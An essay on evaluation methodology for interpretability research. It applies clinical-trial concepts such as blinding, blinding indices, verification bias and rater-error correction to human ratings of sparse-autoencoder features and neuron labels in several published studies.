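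Such a small share of changed verdicts can matter that much because the errors all favour the same method. Suppose a blinded rater judges 100 features from each of two methods and finds 20 uninterpretable in each group, an odds ratio of 1. An unblinded rater who prefers the first method changes three verdicts in each group, so the counts become 17 and 23. Only 3% of the verdicts have changed, but the odds ratio is now (17/83) / (23/77), or 0.69, which exaggerates the first method's advantage by 31%. The two raters could also disagree about dozens of other features without changing the totals, as long as those disagreements cancelled out within each group. High agreement between a blinded and an unblinded rater is therefore poor evidence that the lack of blinding did not bias the results.

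Later reviews qualify the finding. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* (2016) pooled four large analyses that covered both objective outcomes (such as death) and subjective ones, and found practically no difference between trials with and without blinded assessors. The ratio of their odds ratios was 1.01 (95% confidence interval 0.90 to 1.13). For subjective yes-or-no outcomes alone the ratio was 0.64 (0.43 to 0.96), but this result came from a single analysis and repeats the 36% figure given earlier. *The impact of blinding on trial results* (2023), which used 1,579 trials with yes-or-no outcomes, found moderate-certainty evidence from comparisons within trials that unblinded assessors overestimate benefits, but only low-certainty evidence from comparisons between trials.

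The case for blinding is strongest where the outcome is a matter of judgment, as it clearly is when evaluators decide whether a feature is interpretable. *Blinded Outcome Assessment Was Infrequently Used and Poorly Reported in Open Trials* cites earlier estimates of the effect of blinding that range from 27% to 68% depending on the type of outcome, and there is no good reason to expect feature labels to fall at any particular point in that range. According to *Blinding in Clinical Trials*, no analytical technique reliably corrects for the bias from unblinded evaluation once it is in the data.

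### One blinded annotator at Anthropic

Bricken and colleagues hand-picked the features they examined in detail, including the Arabic-script feature, so they also asked how interpretable a typical feature is. They trusted no metric more than human judgment. One of them, Adam Jermyn, scored a random set of features and neurons as a "blinded annotator", presumably without being told which were which.

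The team had noticed that many neurons seem to have one meaning if you look only at their strongest activations, but turn out to have several when you also look at weaker ones. They therefore divided each unit's range, from zero to its maximum activation, into 11 equal intervals and sampled evenly from these. Jermyn formed one interpretation of the whole unit, then scored each sampled interval against it. The work was slow, and he scored 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons, about two and a half per unit.

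The rubric, which Jermyn wrote with his colleague Nick Turner, has six steps. "Promoted tokens" here are tokens the feature makes the model more likely to produce next.

| Step | Points |
|---|---|
| Form an interpretation from the promoted tokens and the activations in all intervals | – |
| Rate your confidence in it | 0–3 |
| Rate how well the highly activating tokens fit it | 0–5 |
| Rate how well the promoted tokens fit it | 0–3 |
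| If some promoted tokens don't fit, is there a gap in strength between those and the ones that do? | 0 or 1 |
| Rate how specific the interpretation is | 0–3 |

The points add up to 15, but the maximum is 14 because a unit can't get both full marks for its promoted tokens and the extra point for a gap. Full marks require all the promoted tokens to fit, and the extra point is available only when some don't. A unit whose promoted tokens all fit gets 3 + 0 for the two steps, and one with a few misfits but a clear gap can get 2 + 1, so the total doesn't distinguish them.

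The median feature interval scored 12, and the median neuron scored 0. A score of 0 meant that Jermyn could not form a hypothesis. The team considered features "quite interpretable" above a score of 8, a threshold they described as very subjective. Confidence, specificity and the fit of the promoted tokens all concern the interpretation of the whole unit, and together they are worth 9 points. In principle, an interval could therefore pass the threshold even if none of its activating tokens fitted the interpretation. An annotator would probably lower the confidence rating in such a case, but the rubric doesn't require it.

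Bricken and colleagues concluded from these scores that features are substantially more interpretable than neurons. The comparison is fair only if Jermyn did not favour the features, and the blinding may have been hard to maintain. The neuron that correlated best with their feature for base64, a way of writing data as strings of letters and digits, also fired on code, HTML labels and parts of web addresses. Jermyn, who helped draft the paper, knew that neurons tend to mix topics, so he could have guessed that a unit like this was a neuron. He may also have recognised some features from earlier work on the project.

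A rater can guess a unit's type correctly without being biased. Patients in a drug trial may guess that they received the drug because they got better. Similarly, the rubric was designed partly to detect mixtures of topics, so a neuron that has one deserves its low score. Bias arises if the guess itself changes the score. For instance, Jermyn might have given up sooner on a unit he took for a neuron, and a unit without an interpretation gets 0. This is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because half or more of the neurons' scores were at the very bottom of the scale, and he would have had to overlook a clear meaning repeatedly.

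Two automated tests point the same way without relying on Jermyn. Claude, Anthropic's language model, predicted activations from written explanations better for features than for neurons. It also used the explanations to judge whether a unit would promote a given token. Guessing would have scored 50% on this task, and Claude averaged 74% for features and 58% for neurons. (The team also ran a control with shuffled model weights, which a later section covers.)

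These tests support the ranking, but they offer less support for the claim that features are interpretable in absolute terms. For that claim, using a single annotator is a serious limitation. A median of 12 describes how the features looked to one expert who had helped to write the rubric. A more sceptical rater might have given 9, and the variance between raters can't be estimated from one rater, however many features are scored. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher from outside Anthropic, trained an SAE on a different one-layer model and reported, in a comment published with the paper, that a significant fraction of its features were interpretable. This is useful evidence that the effect isn't peculiar to one model or laboratory, but "a significant fraction" can't be converted into a score.

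The sample also limits what "typical" can mean. Of the 4,096 features, the team excluded 168 that never fired on 100 million examples and 292 that fired on fewer than one in a million. Excluding the features that never fired is reasonable because they have nothing to label, but the rare ones did fire, and the team had the impression that almost none of them were interpretable. The excluded features make up 11% of the dictionary, so including them would not by itself lower the median of 12 by much.

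The even sampling across intervals probably matters more. Weak activations are usually far more common than strong ones, so an interval near the maximum may contain a tiny share of the inputs on which a feature fires and still count as much as an interval near zero. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* raises this objection to the team's 2024 follow-up study, which also showed examples from evenly spaced intervals. It proposes using deciles, each containing a tenth of the activations, or at least printing the share next to each group of examples ("0.4% of activations"). The objection also applies to the 2023 scores. Jermyn found the higher intervals more consistent with his interpretations than the lower ones, so weighting each interval by how often it occurs would almost certainly lower the scores.

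*The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* makes a more basic criticism, that ranking features by how well their activations can be explained assumes each feature should have a single meaning. The rubric does call for one interpretation, so a neuron that fires only on Korean text and HTTP requests would score badly even though a person could describe it completely in one sentence. To that extent, the gap in scores between features and neurons measures whether a unit has one meaning somewhat more directly than it measures whether people can understand the unit.

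Bricken and colleagues listed caveats to their experiments but wrote that they did not believe these affected the results. They invited readers to open the public feature browser, sort the features at random and repeat the exercise. Doing so gives a useful second opinion on the features, but unlike the original exercise it is not blinded, because readers know whether they have opened the page for features or the page for neurons.

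### A paired comparison with twelve raters

Blinding is easier to maintain when the things being compared look alike. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, compared two kinds of SAE. In a standard SAE, the penalty that keeps most features inactive also makes the active ones too weak. The Gated SAE, developed at Google DeepMind, computes whether a feature is active separately from how strongly it activates, and applies the penalty only to the first computation. It reconstructed the model's activations better, and the team wanted to check that the Gated SAE's features were no harder to interpret.

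Five raters judged 150 features from the language model Pythia-2.8B, and seven judged 192 from another, Gemma-7B. The features came from several layers and from three sites in each: the attention output, the neuron block's output, and the main stream of activations running through the model. Raters saw the features in random order and were not told which SAE, site or layer each came from. They wrote an explanation if they could find one and answered "Yes", "Maybe" or "No" to whether the feature was interpretable, paying particular attention to the most strongly activating examples. This focus makes the question easier than the one Jermyn faced, for the reason his team gave.

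This study's strength is its paired design. For each combination of model, layer and site, every rater judged features from both kinds of SAE. The analysis scored "No" as 0, "Maybe" as 1 and "Yes" as 2, then subtracted one score from the other within each pair. A rater's harshness affects both scores, so it cancels, as does the difficulty of a particular layer. A design in which different people rate each method has no comparable protection.

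The Gated features scored 0.13 points higher on average (90% confidence interval 0 to 0.26), equivalent to 13 features in every 100 moving up one step, for example from "Maybe" to "Yes". The one-sided test gave p = .060, which means that if the two kinds were equally interpretable, a result at least this favourable to Gated SAEs would occur about 6% of the time. A two-sided test would give a p-value of roughly .12. The evidence was weaker for each model alone (p = .15 for Pythia and .13 for Gemma).

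Rajamanoharan and colleagues concluded that the Gated features were at least comparable to the standard ones, but they could not tell whether they were better. The interval supports this conclusion. Its lower end is about zero, so there is little reason to fear that Gated features are much worse, which was the practical worry. The study does not show that the two kinds are equal, since an advantage of a quarter of a point is also compatible with the results.

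Because of a debugging problem, the raters judged the attention features from Gemma, about a third of the Gemma set, separately from the rest, so they knew which site these features came from. This leak in the blinding does not affect the main result, because both members of a pair came from the same site and knowing the site gave no clue to which kind of SAE had produced a feature. It could bias a comparison between sites, since a rater who expects attention features to be confusing might give up on them sooner.

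A leak about which kind of SAE a feature came from would be more damaging, and it is conceivable. Standard SAEs tend to have many very weak activations that a Gated SAE's threshold removes. If the display included a histogram of activations, the expert raters might have learned to recognise Gated SAE features by their lack of weak activations. The paper describes hiding each feature's source from the raters, which is different from hiding the study's purpose. Its introduction calls the study "double-blind", a term that in drug trials usually covers the patients as well as those who treat or assess them. Hróbjartsson considers the term ambiguous even there. Features, unlike patients, can't be blinded, so a list of what the raters didn't know is more informative than the term.

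### The JumpReLU study and later designs

Later in 2024, much of the same team repeated the exercise with three kinds of SAE and a broader display. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) introduced the JumpReLU SAE, in which each feature has its own threshold and outputs zero below it. The team compared it with the Gated SAE and the TopK SAE, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features on each input. The raters saw features from 81 SAEs trained on Gemma 2 9B, covering three layers, three sites, the three kinds of SAE and three levels of sparsity. Five raters each judged one feature from every SAE, in random order, giving 405 ratings.

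This time the raters saw examples from the full range of activations and decided whether the feature was "mostly monosemantic". The wider range addresses the weakness of looking mainly at the strongest examples. The question is also narrower, since a feature with two clear meanings should now get a "No".

The three kinds received similar ratings, but each had only 135, so how similar they really are is less certain. If about half of the ratings were "Yes", the margin of error on the difference between two kinds would be around 12 percentage points. The paper reported a separate interval for each kind of SAE and didn't use the pairing that had made the earlier comparison more precise, though the design would have allowed it. In a larger automated test, with 1,000 features from each SAE, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found a small advantage for JumpReLU over Gated SAEs, which a human study of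 this size could easily have missed.

Compared with the Anthropic study, both DeepMind studies use several raters, expose every rater to every method and conceal more about where a feature came from. Some recent work reduces the need for trust in another way, by replacing the verdict "interpretable" with a task that has a right answer. Paulo and Belrose ask for the intruder among five inputs, and a rater who wishes a method well can't find more intruders by being generous. Recruiting people from outside the field, as Colin and colleagues did for their clicking and naming tasks, makes it less likely that raters know or care which model should win. Neither measure removes the need for blinding altogether. Raters may still try harder on a method they favour, and the correct answers must stay hidden until they have finished. (Blinded studies from 2026 come up later, with agreement and with language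 models as raters.)

### Testing whether the blinding held

Researchers can find out whether raters knew the source of a feature by asking them to guess it. For a comparison of SAE features and neurons, the options would be "SAE feature", "neuron" and "don't know", with a line for the reason. One common measure from clinical trials, Bang's blinding index, is calculated separately for each source:

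index = (correct guesses − wrong guesses) / all answers, including "don't know"

Random guessing would produce an index of 0, while 1 means that every guess was right and −1 means that every guess was wrong. Suppose that raters judge 100 SAE features and guess right on 60, wrong on 20 and don't know on 20. The index is 0.40, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.24 to 0.56. For 100 neurons, with 50 right, 30 wrong and 20 unknown, the index is 0.20 (0.03 to 0.37). Both intervals exclude zero, so these raters guessed better than chance on both the features and the neurons. The intervals are too narrow if a few raters made all the guesses, because the calculation treats every guess as independent.

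Calculating the index separately for each source can show a bias in raters' guesses that overall accuracy hides. If raters answer "SAE feature" every time, they are right half the time on a balanced set, as they would be under perfect blinding. The index, however, is 1 for SAE features and −1 for the other source. These raters can't tell the sources apart, but they believe everything comes from an SAE, and if they think well of SAEs, all their scores may be too high.

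Researchers should ask raters to guess the source after the rating, because asking before it encourages them to think about the source while they judge. The drawback is that the guess may just follow the rating. A rater who found a feature clear and believes that SAE features are clear will guess "SAE feature". To partly separate this effect from a real failure of blinding, researchers should recalculate the index among units that received the same rating. If raters can still tell the sources apart among units they all rated "Yes", something other than interpretability is probably revealing the source, and the raters' written reasons may show what it is.

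Trying to correct for poor blinding by analysing only the units whose source the raters guessed wrongly creates a new bias. The neurons that raters mistook for SAE features are likely to be the clearest neurons, and the SAE features mistaken for neurons the most confusing features, so the restricted sample would understate any real difference between the two.

A small pilot can catch many leaks before the main study begins. A few colleagues look at the rating screen with the example text removed, leaving only the histogram, the firing frequency and the layout, and guess which method each feature came from. If they beat chance, the researchers should remove the element responsible or make it look the same for every method. They should also remove feature numbers, since many of the numbers in an SAE with 131,000 features are too high to come from a layer of a few thousand neurons.

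Guessing tests show whether raters knew the source but not whether the knowledge changed their ratings. To measure that, researchers can copy the design of the trials that Hróbjartsson and colleagues collected and randomly assign raters to two groups that rate the same features, only one of which is told the source of every feature. If the informed raters put a new method 0.30 points ahead and the blinded raters put it 0.13 points ahead, knowing the source added about 0.17 points to the method's lead, subject to the usual margin of error. The study's main result should then come from the blinded group alone.

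## Reference standards and verification bias

Testing a label means comparing the feature's activations with a reference standard, which is a record of which inputs contain the concept. For most labels, this record consists of people's judgments. In medicine, the reference standard is usually more reliable than the test it checks. For example, a biopsy is better evidence of cancer than a blood test. With feature labels, nearly all the error is in the reference standard, because a computer calculates the activations exactly.

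Some features can be checked against a better standard than a rater's opinion. For an Arabic script feature, a computer can recognise which inputs contain the script. In an image classifier, each final-layer neuron has a known meaning because training ties it to a class such as "goldfish". Oikarinen and colleagues used these neurons in 2025 to test evaluation methods. For other features, the quality of the evaluation depends on which inputs people judge and how often they misjudge them.

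### Inputs that the label has already seen

In medicine, incorporation bias occurs when researchers score a test against a diagnosis that was based partly on that test's result. If doctors count a shadow on a scan as part of the evidence for pneumonia, the scan will seem to detect pneumonia very well.

A similar circularity can inflate ratings of labels. If a rater judges a label against the same 20 examples the writer designed it to summarise, it will fit them.

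To avoid this problem, researchers divide the data before anyone writes a label, then write the label from one part and test it on the other. Oikarinen and colleagues advise keeping the two sets disjoint to avoid overfitting, which means fitting the particular examples instead of the pattern behind them. Dividing text by document is safer than dividing it by passage, since passages from the same article often share names and phrasing.

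Held-out inputs solve only part of the problem. If they are also chosen from those that activate the feature most strongly, a label that is too broad will fit them as well as it fit the first set.

### Checking only what the test has flagged

Verification bias occurs when a test's result influences which cases get the reference standard. In prostate cancer screening, for example, doctors recommend a biopsy only to men whose blood level of prostate-specific antigen (PSA) is above a threshold, such as 4 ng/ml. As *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* explains, this leaves little information about whether men below the threshold have cancer. A man whose cancer the blood test missed usually has no biopsy, so the study doesn't count him as a miss. According to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, verification bias makes a test's sensitivity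 look too high and its specificity look too low.

The same thing happens when raters see only active inputs. Suppose that a feature fires on 1,000 of 1,000,000 inputs:

| | Concept present | Concept absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Feature active** | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| **Feature silent** | 9,000 | 990,000 | 999,000 |

Raters check the active inputs and find the concept in 90% of them, which is the feature's precision. The feature fires on 900 of the 9,900 inputs that carry the concept, so its sensitivity is 9.1%. If the researchers calculated sensitivity from the checked inputs alone, they would find no misses and report 100%.

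The correlation between the feature's firing and the concept combines both kinds of failure. With A to D standing for the four cells as before, it is

(AD − BC) / √[(A + B)(C + D)(A + C)(B + D)]

which here comes to 0.28. When the feature and the concept are both rare, this is close to the square root of precision times sensitivity (0.29 in this case). A correlation of about 0.3 can therefore come from a feature that is usually right and rarely fires, or from one that has both a precision and a sensitivity of 30%.

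### Correcting for the unchecked inputs

Begg and Greenes proposed the standard correction in 1983. It uses the proportions found among the people who had the reference test to estimate how many of the others have the disease, as *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* describes. For a feature, the corrected sensitivity is

sensitivity = N₁p₁ / (N₁p₁ + N₀p₀)

The computer counts N₁ active inputs and N₀ silent inputs. The concept appears in a share p₁ of the checked active inputs and a share p₀ of the checked silent inputs.

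In the example, raters could check all 1,000 active inputs and a random sample of 10,000 silent ones. About 90 of the sampled silent inputs would carry the concept. Each represents 99.9 silent inputs (999,000 / 10,000), so there are an estimated 9,000 misses, and the sensitivity is 900 / 9,900, or 9.1%. By chance, the sample could easily have contained 72 or 109 misses instead of 90, so the 95% confidence interval for the sensitivity is roughly 7.7% to 11.2%.

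The correction works only if the checked silent inputs are typical of all silent inputs. It would fail if the researchers had searched for silent inputs that looked relevant and multiplied their counts by 99.9.

The correction also requires enough silent inputs. In an automated scoring method from the research group EleutherAI, the test set for each feature includes 20 random inputs on which it doesn't fire. For the feature in the example, 20 silent inputs would contain no instance of the concept 83% of the time, and the corrected sensitivity would be 100%. If they contained one instance, it would count as 49,950 misses and the estimate would fall to 1.8%. No sample of 20 gives an estimate near the true sensitivity of 9.1%. The simulation study on prostate screening likewise found the statistical corrections inadequate when there are few false negatives.

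Researchers often want to compare several features that might represent the same concept. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* applies the method to three screening tests when the decision to verify depends on all three results. Three features would divide the inputs into eight groups by which ones fired. Raters would check a random sample from each group, including the group where none fired, and the researchers would scale up each sample to its group's full size. They could then use the same judgments to evaluate all three features.

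Another shortcut is to use a weaker reference standard for the silent inputs. The PIOPED study tested a lung scan for detecting blood clots against angiography, an X-ray of the blood vessels. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* reports that only 57 of the 131 patients with normal or near-normal scans had angiography. For the other 74, the researchers relied on follow-up, which found no evidence of a clot. Using a better standard for the positives than for the negatives tends to overestimate both sensitivity and specificity. A study of labels has a similar problem if people judge the active inputs but a keyword search checks the silent ones. If the search found only half of the 9,000 misses in the example, the sensitivity would appear to be 17%.

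Some summary measures, such as the positive likelihood ratio, are also very unstable when specificity is close to 100%. This ratio, sensitivity / (1 − specificity), is how many times as common a positive result is among people with the disease as among those without it. In *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure*, estimates of the ratio for a needle test for breast cancer ran from 16 to 603, depending on the method of analysis. In the example here, the ratio is about 900. If raters reclassified 50 of the 100 false alarms as hits, it would rise to about 1,900, though precision would rise only from 90% to 95%. It is therefore safer to publish the four counts than the ratio.

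### What rater error does to a rare concept

The example so far assumes that raters make no mistakes. Suppose instead that they are wrong 13% of the time, whether or not the concept is present. Among the 10,000 silent inputs, they would correctly flag about 78 of the 90 that carry the concept and wrongly flag about 1,288 of the other 9,910.

Multiplying the 1,367 flags by 99.9 gives an estimate of about 136,500 misses instead of 9,000, which lowers the estimated sensitivity to 0.6%. Using careless raters to check silent inputs makes the feature look far worse than it is, whereas checking only active inputs made it look far better.

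If the researchers know the error rate *e*, they can correct for it:

true share = (observed share − *e*) / (1 − 2*e*)

This gives (0.1367 − 0.13) / 0.74, or 0.9%, which is right. But the estimate depends on a small difference between two much larger numbers, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about zero to 1.8%. It also requires a very precise error rate. Researchers who believed the rate was 12.5% instead of 13% would estimate 15,500 misses.

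The example is probably too pessimistic about raters' errors on random silent inputs. People seldom mistake a lorry for a mountain goat, so their error rate should be lower on these inputs than on ones that resemble the concept. But even a 1% false-flag rate would produce 99 false flags, more than the number of real instances in the sample. When a concept is rare, the study design therefore needs to help offset the errors that even careful raters make.

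### Choosing which inputs to show

In *Beyond Top Activations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2026) addressed both problems for image models. They wanted to measure the correlation between a neuron's activation and the presence of the concept across all 50,000 images in a standard collection. At their prices, having people check every image for one label would cost about $600.

The correlation is an average over images:

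ρ = (1/n) Σᵢ āᵢ c̄ᵢ

Here āᵢ is the neuron's activation on image i and c̄ᵢ is the presence of the concept, both standardized to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For a rare concept, most of the products āᵢc̄ᵢ are close to zero and a few are very large, so a random sample will probably miss the large ones.

Importance sampling draws the influential images more often and gives each of them less weight. If *p* is an image's chance of selection under plain random sampling and *q* is its actual chance, the researchers multiply its product by *p*/*q*. The factor of 99.9 for silent inputs follows the same principle, with one weight for a whole group. The estimate varies least when *q* is proportional to |āᵢ c̄ᵢ|, but nobody knows c̄ᵢ before the raters have looked. The team therefore used estimates from SigLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits an image, and mixed in some plain random sampling:

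*q*(x) = 0.8 *q*_SigLIP(x) + 0.2 *p*(x)

Although the second term is small, it guards against verification bias. Without it, raters would never see images that SigLIP scored as very unlikely to show the concept, and any instances among those images would go uncounted. The term gives every image at least a fifth of its ordinary chance of selection, so no weight can exceed 5.

How much the method saves depends on how well SigLIP recognises the concept. The supplement to *Beyond Top Activations* groups 2,048 neurons by SigLIP's AUC, the probability that it scores a random image containing the concept above one that lacks it. The errors below are relative errors in the correlation, using 180 images per neuron:

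| SigLIP's AUC for the concept | Neurons | Error with random sampling | Error with guided sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.6 | 217 | 27% | 27% |
| 0.6–0.8 | 209 | 41% | 35% |
| 0.8–0.95 | 204 | 45% | 30% |
| 0.95–0.99 | 359 | 51% | 21% |
| Above 0.99 | 1,059 | 68% | 9% |

When SigLIP's accuracy was close to chance, using it to guide the selection neither helped nor hurt. The large savings are for concepts that a cheap model can already detect, and for a subtle concept in text there may be no such model. The team also tried guiding the selection by the neuron's activation alone, which needs no model. This clearly beat random sampling but did less well than using SigLIP, as expected, because activations can't show which of the inputs that don't activate the neuron are likely to contain the concept.

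### Combining several ratings

To deal with mistakes, the team collected several yes-or-no ratings per image and calculated the probability that the concept is present. If *C* means that it is present and *R* is the set of ratings, Bayes' rule gives

P(*C* | *R*) = P(*R* | *C*) P(*C*) / [P(*R* | *C*) P(*C*) + P(*R* | not *C*) P(not *C*)]

P(*C*) is the prior, the probability before anyone has rated the image. The team assumed that all raters err independently and at the same rate, which they estimated at about 23%. Each "yes" then multiplies the odds by 0.77/0.23, or 3.3, and each "no" divides them by the same number. The prior was either a flat 5% for every image or an estimate from SigLIP. With three raters, the results look like this (the two SigLIP priors are invented for illustration):

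| "Yes" ratings out of three | Majority vote | Flat prior of 5% | SigLIP prior of 60% | SigLIP prior of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.1% | 4% | 0.003% |
| 1 | 0% | 1.5% | 31% | 0.03% |
| 2 | 100% | 15% | 83% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 100% | 66% | 98% | 3.6% |

Under the flat prior, two votes out of three are weak evidence, which is sensible when a concept is rare and raters are often wrong. A majority vote of three such raters would still be wrong 13% of the time, and an image with two votes would count fully as an instance of the concept.

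The assumption that raters make errors independently is doubtful. If three people all mistake an ibex for a goat, their agreement adds little evidence. The supplement to *Beyond Top Activations* reports a version in which the error rate varies by image and concept, and it performed about the same, though slightly worse overall. The 23% error rate is also uncertain. The team calculated it from the collection's own labels, which they acknowledge contain errors and ambiguity, so some of the answers counted as mistakes must have been correct.

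### What the study found

The team first tested the two techniques on ten neurons of ResNet-50, with nine ratings for each of 600 images per neuron. The class labels of the photographs served as the truth. Guided sampling cut the number of images needed by a factor of about 13, and combining ratings with Bayes' rule cut the number of ratings per image by about 3. Together they reduced the cost about 40 times, compared with random sampling and majority votes. (The 2025 preprint gave these savings as about 30, 5 and 150 times.)

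They then used the techniques to compare five ways of labelling neurons. Each method labelled the same 100 random neurons from ResNet-50 and 100 from ViT-B-16. In each task, a worker on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw a label and 15 images and selected those that showed the concept. A task paid five cents and took about 15 seconds. Three people rated each of 180 images per label. Evaluating all 1,000 labels cost $2,160, and would have cost about $90,000 without the techniques.

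The average correlations were:

| Method | ResNet-50, flat prior | ResNet-50, SigLIP prior | ViT-B-16, flat prior | ViT-B-16, SigLIP prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.126 | 0.180 | 0.102 | 0.245 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.102 | 0.136 | 0.093 | 0.157 |
| INVERT | 0.098 | 0.147 | 0.064 | 0.117 |
| DnD | 0.101 | 0.118 | 0.069 | 0.090 |
| MAIA | 0.088 | 0.099 | 0.056 | 0.126 |

Linear Explanations ranked first every time. The team thinks this is because it is the only one of the five methods that chooses a label to fit the whole range of activations. MAIA and DnD use large language models to write labels and focus on the strongest activations, which tends to make the labels too specific. MAIA also sometimes returned the label "Undetermined Selectivity", which raters cannot look for in a photograph.

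All the averages are low, partly because rater error weakens any correlation and partly because many ResNet-50 neurons respond to several things (one responds to both trains and invertebrates). A few individual neurons in ViT-B-16 did much better, scoring above 0.5, including one that seems to fire only on mountain goats such as the Alpine ibex.

The evidence for the winner's lead is weaker than it looks in the table. With the flat prior, the lead over CLIP-Dissect isn't statistically significant on either model (p = 0.06 and 0.43). The supplement to *Beyond Top Activations* reports p = 0.008 for the lead over INVERT on ResNet-50, but a two-sample t-test on its printed means and standard errors (0.126 ± 0.011 and 0.098 ± 0.010) gives about 0.06. A paired test would suit the data better, because every method labelled the same neurons.

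The study also departed from the advice Oikarinen and colleagues had given the year before, because it took the raters' images from the same collection that most of the methods had used to produce their labels. This overlap probably has little effect on a method that picks one concept by its fit to tens of thousands of images, but it could favour the methods that fitted those images most closely.

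### A model's opinion in a human result

Using SigLIP to choose images is fairly harmless, because the weights correct for the choice. It is more contentious as a prior, because the score then combines SigLIP's estimates with human judgments. In the illustration above, a prior of 0.1% outweighs the judgments of three people who all say that the concept is present.

The prior also changes the ranking. On ResNet-50 it moves INVERT from fourth place to second, and on ViT-B-16 it moves MAIA from last to third and DnD from third to last. The preprint showed a smaller change on ResNet-50, with second and third place swapped. The supplement calls the order of the methods "quite consistent", but this is true only of the top of the ranking. The differences between lower-ranked methods are mostly within the margin of error, so a small effect from the prior can reorder them.

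The winning version of Linear Explanations also uses SigLIP to choose its labels, so the prior, which comes from a closely related model, may inflate its score. This circularity would be a form of incorporation bias, but the scores are inconclusive. Linear Explanations gained the most from the prior in absolute terms on both models. In relative terms, INVERT gained slightly more on ResNet-50, and MAIA gained almost as much on ViT-B-16. Replacing SigLIP with its successor, SigLIP 2, hardly changed the results, though two models of the same family may share their mistakes.

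The argument for the SigLIP prior is that it makes the answers more accurate. In the test with known classes, the expected error at the main study's budget was about 20% with the SigLIP prior and 25% with a flat one. A flat prior is also an assumption, and a crude one, since it assigns a 5% chance that a photograph of a kitchen shows an ibex. The supplement recommends using SigLIP alone below about 100 ratings per label, a mixture of SigLIP and human ratings between 100 and 1,000, and human ratings alone above that. It takes about 800 human ratings to match the accuracy of SigLIP alone. The main study collected 540 per label, so by this estimate its human-only results were less accurate than SigLIP's would have been.

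That comparison favours SigLIP, however, because the test used familiar photographic classes and took the correct answers from their names. Labels such as "Vibrant Green Elements in Nature", which MAIA produced for one neuron, are vaguer, and nobody has measured SigLIP's accuracy on them here. A sound practice is to publish both versions, as the team did, and to treat the flat-prior version as the human result. It is then reasonable to conclude, tentatively, that Linear Explanations ranks first, but not to draw conclusions about the order of the other four.

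### Which scores can detect a bad label

Even with perfect judgments of the right inputs, an evaluation fails if its score can't distinguish a good label from a bad one. Oikarinen and colleagues devised two tests for this in 2025. They started with a neuron and the correct record of where its concept occurs. In the missing labels test, they erased a random half of the recorded occurrences, as if the label were too specific. In the extra labels test, they added random false occurrences until the total had doubled, as if the label were too broad. A useful score should fall in both tests. A score passed if it fell by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for over 90% of neurons in every version of the tests.

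They tried 18 scores on image and language models. Precision (their "recall") never fell in the extra labels test, because marking the concept in more places can't reduce the share of active inputs that carry it. Sensitivity fell in the missing labels test for only 46% of neurons. The five scores that passed were:

- the ordinary correlation
- cosine similarity
- F1, the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity
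- intersection over union, which is A / (A + B + C)
- AUPRC, which summarises the trade-off between precision and sensitivity over all thresholds

For the feature that fires on 1,000 inputs in a million, F1 is 0.17 and intersection over union is 0.09, so both would reveal the missing 9,000. Plain accuracy is 99.1% because the feature and the concept are both absent from nearly every input, which is why accuracy failed both tests.

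A sound score can still fail if the sample is poor. Many automated evaluations, including the test in which Claude predicted the activations of Bricken and colleagues' features, use half top-activating inputs and half random ones. With 25 inputs of each kind, correlation detected extra labels for only 60% of neurons, compared with 99.9% with a representative sample. For the feature in the example, 25 random inputs would contain at least one instance of the concept only about 22% of the time.

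Oikarinen and colleagues also checked how well each score ranks correct labels above wrong ones for neurons whose meaning is known. Correlation averaged 0.88, on a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing is close to 0. With top-and-random sampling, it averaged 0.66, about the same as precision alone (0.67). Passing the tests is necessary but doesn't prove a score reliable. For example, cosine similarity passed even though it is very sensitive to a neuron's average activation.

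### Writing new inputs to look for misses

Searching a million inputs that don't activate a feature for 9,000 misses takes a lot of work, so some researchers write inputs that should activate it. Tian and colleagues did this in their study of feature sensitivity, without using labels. For each feature, they took 15 short activating examples from 2 million tokens of text, gave them to the language model GPT-4.1-mini, and asked it for ten new passages.

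If a feature does not activate on passages written to fit its label, the label may be wrong or the feature may be unreliable. Leaving the label out of the request avoids this common ambiguity. In early trials, adding automatically written labels to the request made the new passages less likely to activate the feature, which the researchers attributed to labels that were sometimes too general. Their measure in effect assumes a perfect label, so sensitivity will be lower for a real label that is broader than the examples.

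If the language model had copied the examples when writing the new passages, the test would have reused the evidence it started from. Tian and colleagues looked for shared sequences of words and found overlaps of at least five tokens in 3.1% of pairs that matched a new passage with an example, compared with 3.7% of pairs of two examples. Short overlaps were slightly more common in the pairs with a new passage. Copying therefore seems unlikely to have affected the results much.

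The finding that some features with clear meanings often fail to fire depends on whether the passages really resembled the examples. To check this, annotators compared single texts with a feature's activating examples without knowing where the texts came from. There were 102 comparisons:

| Source of the text | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New passage on which the feature stayed silent | 62 | 79% "indistinguishable", one passage "unrelated" |
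| Another real activating example | 24 | 83% "indistinguishable" |
| Passage written for a different feature | 16 | All "weakly related" or "unrelated" |

The last two groups are controls, and they show that the annotators were paying attention and could use the whole scale. The silent passages did almost as well as the real examples, but with so few texts, the four-point difference has a margin of error of about 18 points either way. At least one annotator was also an author of the paper and would have known what result the researchers hoped for, even though the source of each text was hidden.

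A rough correction suggests that the conclusion still holds. If a feature fired on five of its ten passages and only 79% of the five failures were fair tests, about four would be genuine misses, and sensitivity would rise from 50% to 56%. The same correction would raise a feature that fired on two of ten from 20% to 24%, so both features would still be unreliable.

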